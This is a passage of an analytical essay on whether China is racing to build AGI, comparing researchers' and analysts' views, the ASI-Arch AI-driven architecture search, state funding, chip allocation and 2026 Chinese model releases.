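Distillation is better evidence about ability than about goals. It suggests that Chinese companies wanted stronger models and found American ones worth learning from, but the same would be true of a company that only wanted to sell customer-service chatbots. DeepSeek is on the agencies' list and does want AGI, but the evidence for that goal is what Liang has said since 2023.

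## Whether the evidence shows a Chinese race to AGI

Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and public money pays for some of the research towards it. But the public evidence does not show the government racing to get there first. Beijing has set no deadline for AGI and has not gathered the country's scarce chips into one project. Researchers disagree about how to describe this, partly because some write about what companies or officials want, and others about how soon they expect AGI or who is ahead.

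The word "race" adds to the confusion. Helen Toner, who runs CSET, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that a race has a finish line and that crossing it second is worth nothing. AI might be like that if the first laboratory to build self-improving AI gained a permanent lead, but Toner thought this was far from certain and preferred to say that the two countries were competing.

### The case that China is pursuing AGI

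Matthew Johnson makes the boldest claim in an October 2025 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, calling AGI a "top-priority project" in the party's technology planning. He thinks the party can pursue both AGI and everyday applications, because applications bring growth and public support while frontier research gives the state control of the technology. If he is right, China's adoption targets are part of an AGI strategy and can't be taken as evidence that it lacks one.

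Johnson's best evidence comes from bodies below the national leadership. In April 2025 Shanghai's economic commission invited work on "new generation AGI" and listed embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of it. A software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI centre in 2024.

His reading of the national leadership is weaker. He writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and he treats the 2025 study session, which didn't mention AGI either, as a tacit endorsement. If a document supports the theory whether or not it names AGI, no document could count against it.

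The CSET researchers rely more on documents that name the subject. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists two and a half years of official support for AI that acts in the physical world. The list includes a guide from China's National Library of Standards that grades such systems in stages, ending with AGI. It also includes Beijing's February 2025 plan for more than 100 key technologies, about 10,000 robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan. The researchers conclude that China is on a path to enrich itself with AI and achieve AGI at the same time.

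The list shows that robotics has support at every level of government, and that some officials see it as eventually leading to AGI. But the numerical targets in Beijing's plan are for technologies, robots and money, and the city could meet all of them with machines that work only in warehouses.

CSET made a similar argument in reply to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, who had both praised China for applying AI while American companies focused on AGI. CSET agreed that the American focus is too narrow, but argued that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". One of its examples of Chinese investment is DeepSeek, which was funded by its founder's hedge fund profits at the time, so the example shows a Chinese pursuit of AGI but not a state-sponsored one.

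People sometimes count Toner on this side because Toner told NBC News in October 2025 that it was "wrong" to claim China was focusing solely on applications, since some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in AGI. Toner added that this interest was mainly at smaller start-ups such as DeepSeek. Nine days earlier, Toner had told Wiblin that there was little sign of China's leaders sharing Silicon Valley's belief in imminent AGI. The statements are consistent, because some people in a country can want AGI without its leaders racing for it.

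### The case that Beijing is not racing

In early 2025 an anonymous writer for ChinaTalk wrote a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The writer judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government. Officials treated AI as one important technology among many and talked mostly about uses such as industrial automation.

Some of the Skeptic's best evidence is what officials did after the Politburo mentioned tongyong rengong zhineng in 2023. The industry ministry made it a focus of a funding round, but grouped it with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips. Baidu, which showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, also had to wait months to open it to the general public, until the internet regulator had finished its rules and granted a licence.

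Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke reached the same conclusion that September in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and found that most of the influential advisers in Beijing saw today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They think the real race is between American companies, and that these companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

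A secret programme could exist without appearing in any of this evidence, but it would be hard to hide completely because it would need many chips, a lot of electricity and some of the country's best-known researchers.

ChinaTalk's writer also said the verdict would change if the government or major investors were "radically centralizing resources" while changing their tone in public. This test is useful because the writer set it before the events of 2026.

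### Qian's objection and the Shanghai test case

Zilan Qian agrees with the sceptics that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that AGI is close enough to reorganise policy around. But Qian disagrees with their method, because Chinese laboratories have little reason to describe their automation of software work in American terms. An analyst who waits for them to announce recursive self-improvement could therefore miss it.

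Qian's main example is the Shanghai Innovation Institute, which opened in September 2024. Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News describes it as a joint project of the Education Ministry and the city to train leaders in AI. In September 2025, the institute announced its "self-evolving closed loop", along with about 100 neural network designs that its AI had found in two days. Yang (2025) writes in *Young minds, bold dreams* that one such discovery would typically take human experts about 2,000 hours.

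The designs almost certainly came from ASI-Arch, a system that *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) had described two months earlier. ASI-Arch searches for better versions of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation that standard attention needs, but only doubles it for the "linear" versions that ASI-Arch looks for.

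In ASI-Arch, language models fill three roles in a repeating cycle. A "researcher" picks one of the ten best designs so far, studies four others and writes the code for a new one. An "engineer" trains a small model with the new design and fixes any errors. An "analyst" compares the result with earlier experiments and published papers and records the lessons. The score that decides which designs are kept gives equal weight to how well the model learned, how it did on standard tests, and how another language model rated the design. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 hours of chip time, the system had 106 designs that beat the human-made ones it started from.

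This is AI doing AI research, but the evidence that it is recursive is weak. The new designs did not go into the language models that were doing the research. Liu and colleagues also report that the number of successful designs rose in a straight line with computing time, at an average of one for roughly every 190 hours. If the recorded lessons had been making the system a better researcher, one would expect the line to curve upwards. (It could have stayed straight if the remaining designs were also getting harder to find.)

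Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) report in *ASI-Evolve* that a follow-up system also found better ways to clean training data, which raised average test scores by 3.96 points, and better reinforcement learning algorithms. Its attention result again comes from 1,773 rounds and yields 105 designs, so it appears to be the old one. That leaves no second, faster generation to compare with the first.

The example supports Qian's argument less clearly than it seems to. The institute's September announcement may not have mentioned recursive self-improvement, but the July paper, whose authors include members of the institute, calls ASI-Arch "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" and a "blueprint for self-accelerating AI systems". The Shanghai Innovation Institute presented a related project on its website in November 2025 as a way to upgrade industry, but by April 2026 a notice on the same site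 was announcing a new era of "Physical AGI".

The ambitious statements were in the research papers all along, in English. Qian is right that policy documents and official announcements are a poor guide to what a laboratory is doing. But in this case the laboratory's own papers were a good guide, and they included figures that outsiders could check.

The institute's funding doesn't clearly show what the state wants either. Yang reports that national ministries and the city helped it acquire its computing power, and that companies gave it 500 million yuan (about $70 million). The state therefore supported people who write about superintelligence, but also their colleagues' work on robots for assembly lines. A ministry might have funded both simply because it wanted more AI graduates.

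### State money and central direction

The largest figure in the ChinaTalk debate is the 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) that the Bank of China promised in January 2025 to provide over five years. That is about $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and its partners intended to spend on Stargate, their American data-centre project. The Chinese sum was to include loans, bonds and insurance, and to cover robots, drones, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as AI models. The Guardian's *China lags behind US at AI frontier but could quickly catch up* cites a reported $100 billion in support for AI data centres since 2021.

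Spending specifically on AGI is much harder to find. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had about $300 million, which ended up funding dozens of small studies. The Washington Times (2025), reporting on CSET's work, found it difficult to determine how much the government and party-controlled bodies spend on alternative routes to AGI. Both sides of the debate have reason for caution, since the lack of a total doesn't mean the spending is small.

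Johnson and the sceptics differ most on central direction. Johnson describes a "new national system" that mobilises ministries, elite laboratories and companies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which relays reports from Shanghai in July, describes a looser system. Local leaders offer AI companies office space, some compute and introductions to officials. These leaders' superiors assess them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. None of those four goals requires a local company to aim for AGI.

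The same reports contain some evidence of tighter state control. Central and local governments were seeking shares in start-ups, though companies planning to expand abroad often resisted. DeepSeek had become partly state-owned. The state AI fund contributed 1 billion yuan, only about 2 percent of DeepSeek's funding round, but Graylin thinks the company's valuation also rests on an expectation of long-term state support.

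In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones. The heads of the laboratories told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop releasing models openly. If Beijing imposed such limits, that would be better evidence that leaders see these models as a strategic asset than any phrase in a plan. But a government might protect a valuable technology without trying to turn it into AGI.

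By ChinaTalk's test, the government has moved a little closer to racing for AGI since early 2025. It has bought a stake in a leading laboratory and put a clause about exploring AGI into the Five-Year Plan, but it has not radically centralised anything.

### Who gets the chips

How a government allocates scarce chips is a good indication of its priorities. The ChinaTalk Skeptic cited an estimate that China added more than 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Nobody had built one, because the chips were spread over many smaller sites, some of them underused. The Skeptic concluded that China lacked belief in AGI more than it lacked chips.

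Liang Wenfeng's figures from May 2026 suggest that conclusion is too strong for DeepSeek, which believed in AGI but still couldn't get enough chips. However, they support the sceptics' view of the government. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 8 percent of the chips Liang said he would need to match the largest American models. A government in a hurry to reach AGI could have pressed Huawei to give priority to the country's best-known AGI laboratory, but there is no sign that it did. The government may have preferred other buyers, or Huawei may have had too few chips to meet demand.

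People at the laboratories told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Most training of frontier models therefore still used Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware through partners outside China. A company might accept that arrangement because it works, but it would be a risky basis for a national AGI programme, since foreign governments could cut off the supply.

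Company spending has changed more than state spending. In early 2025 the Skeptic could say that no major Chinese model start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai's value at times passed HK$1 trillion ($127.6 billion) in 2026, although its 2025 revenue was just $106 million. Investors were betting on something much bigger than Z.ai's existing business, so the investor half of ChinaTalk's test has been partly met. But China's main cloud providers spent far less than their American rivals in 2025.

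### What Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 show

A later essay in The Wire China argues that two models from summer 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, shocked sceptics who thought Chinese laboratories were not working at the frontier or had fallen far behind. According to the essay, the sceptics made this mistake because they took Beijing's interest in applications as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled".

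The models were strong. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 reports that on 35 tests published by Moonshot, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies choose which tests they publish, but an outside index ranked K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria said that the two Chinese releases had disproved the idea that the American lead was growing.

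That seriously weakens the claim that China was far behind. It weakens the two sceptical essays less, because they were about intentions. The ChinaTalk essay deliberately left aside whether China could reach AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had already credited Chinese models with matching Western ones in 2024.

One would expect strong models on all three accounts, so their existence can't show which account is right. Johnson would attribute them to a state strategy and the sceptics to competition between companies, while Qian would see them as progress that policy documents had not revealed.

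There is good evidence that Chinese AI companies are competing with one another. Fortune (2026) reports that the country's leading AI company changed from DeepSeek in April to Z.ai in June and Moonshot in July. Moonshot's release of K3 sent Z.ai's shares down 40 percent in two days. Even Meituan, best known for delivering food, released a model that matched American ones from February. Kyle Chan told Scientific American that although Moonshot gave K3 away, it can still make money by selling subscriptions and access through its own servers. A company with these rivals and customers would want to build the best model it could whether or not the government cared about AGI.

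Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) mentions smuggled Nvidia chips and the distillation of American models as other possible explanations for the progress. If they played a large part, K3 is weaker evidence that China can overtake the US, because copying a stronger model is easier than building the first one of its kind.

### Four questions in one dispute

The researchers contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. The table separates the four questions that "Is China racing to AGI?" runs together.

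| Source | Do companies want AGI? | Does the state want it? | Does either expect it soon? | Could China be first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamestown Foundation | Yes, in line with state goals | Yes, as a top priority | Leaders see it as attainable; no date | It could narrow the gap |
| Hannas and colleagues | Yes | Yes, alongside applications | No date | Possibly, by a different route |
| Toner | Some, mainly start-ups | Parts of it | Little sign of this among leaders | Behind in 2025 |
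| ChinaTalk's Skeptic | Some start-ups | Not as a priority | No sign of this among leaders | Left aside |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke | Not their subject | Unclear | Most advisers do not | Not their subject |
| Qian | Yes, a growing number | Curious about it | Slower than American forecasts | Behind on software, with a possible advantage in robots |

Some Chinese companies want AGI, and nobody in the table denies it. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. But Graylin found that by AGI, Chinese laboratories generally mean AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and that they regard it as one long-term goal among several. Even a purely commercial company might want AGI in that sense, because it is not very different from a product that could do the work of an office.

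Support for AGI varies within the Chinese state. The city governments of Shanghai and Beijing have explicitly asked for AGI research. The national leadership has approved of exploring AGI, but it has given firmer orders on chips and AI adoption.

The case for a race is weakest on whether people in China expect AGI soon. AEI, an American think tank, reported that most delegates at one of China's annual political meetings saw AGI as distant, though some had cheered for a "moonshot" a year earlier. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate quotes Gao Wen, who once lectured the Politburo, as writing in 2025 that AI was in transition from "weak" to "strong". But a transition can last for decades, and Gao was not speaking for the leadership. Liang, who is as committed to AGI as anyone in China, would not give his investors a date for it.

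Which country could build AGI first is a separate question from what Beijing wants. DeepSeek or Moonshot might build it while ministers were still focused on putting AI agents in factories, and the government could then take control of it. China's leaders could also decide to race and lose for lack of chips. Toner put China about nine months behind in September 2025. K3 suggested a smaller gap in July 2026, but Axios noted that American companies were already building the next generation of models. If AI systems make more discoveries with more computing time, as ASI-Arch did, the country with more chips would also make discoveries faster.

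Being first might also matter less than the word "race" implies. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. This is good evidence that leads don't last long in today's market, but it doesn't rule out the case Toner described, in which a laboratory's AI becomes so good at improving itself that nobody catches up.
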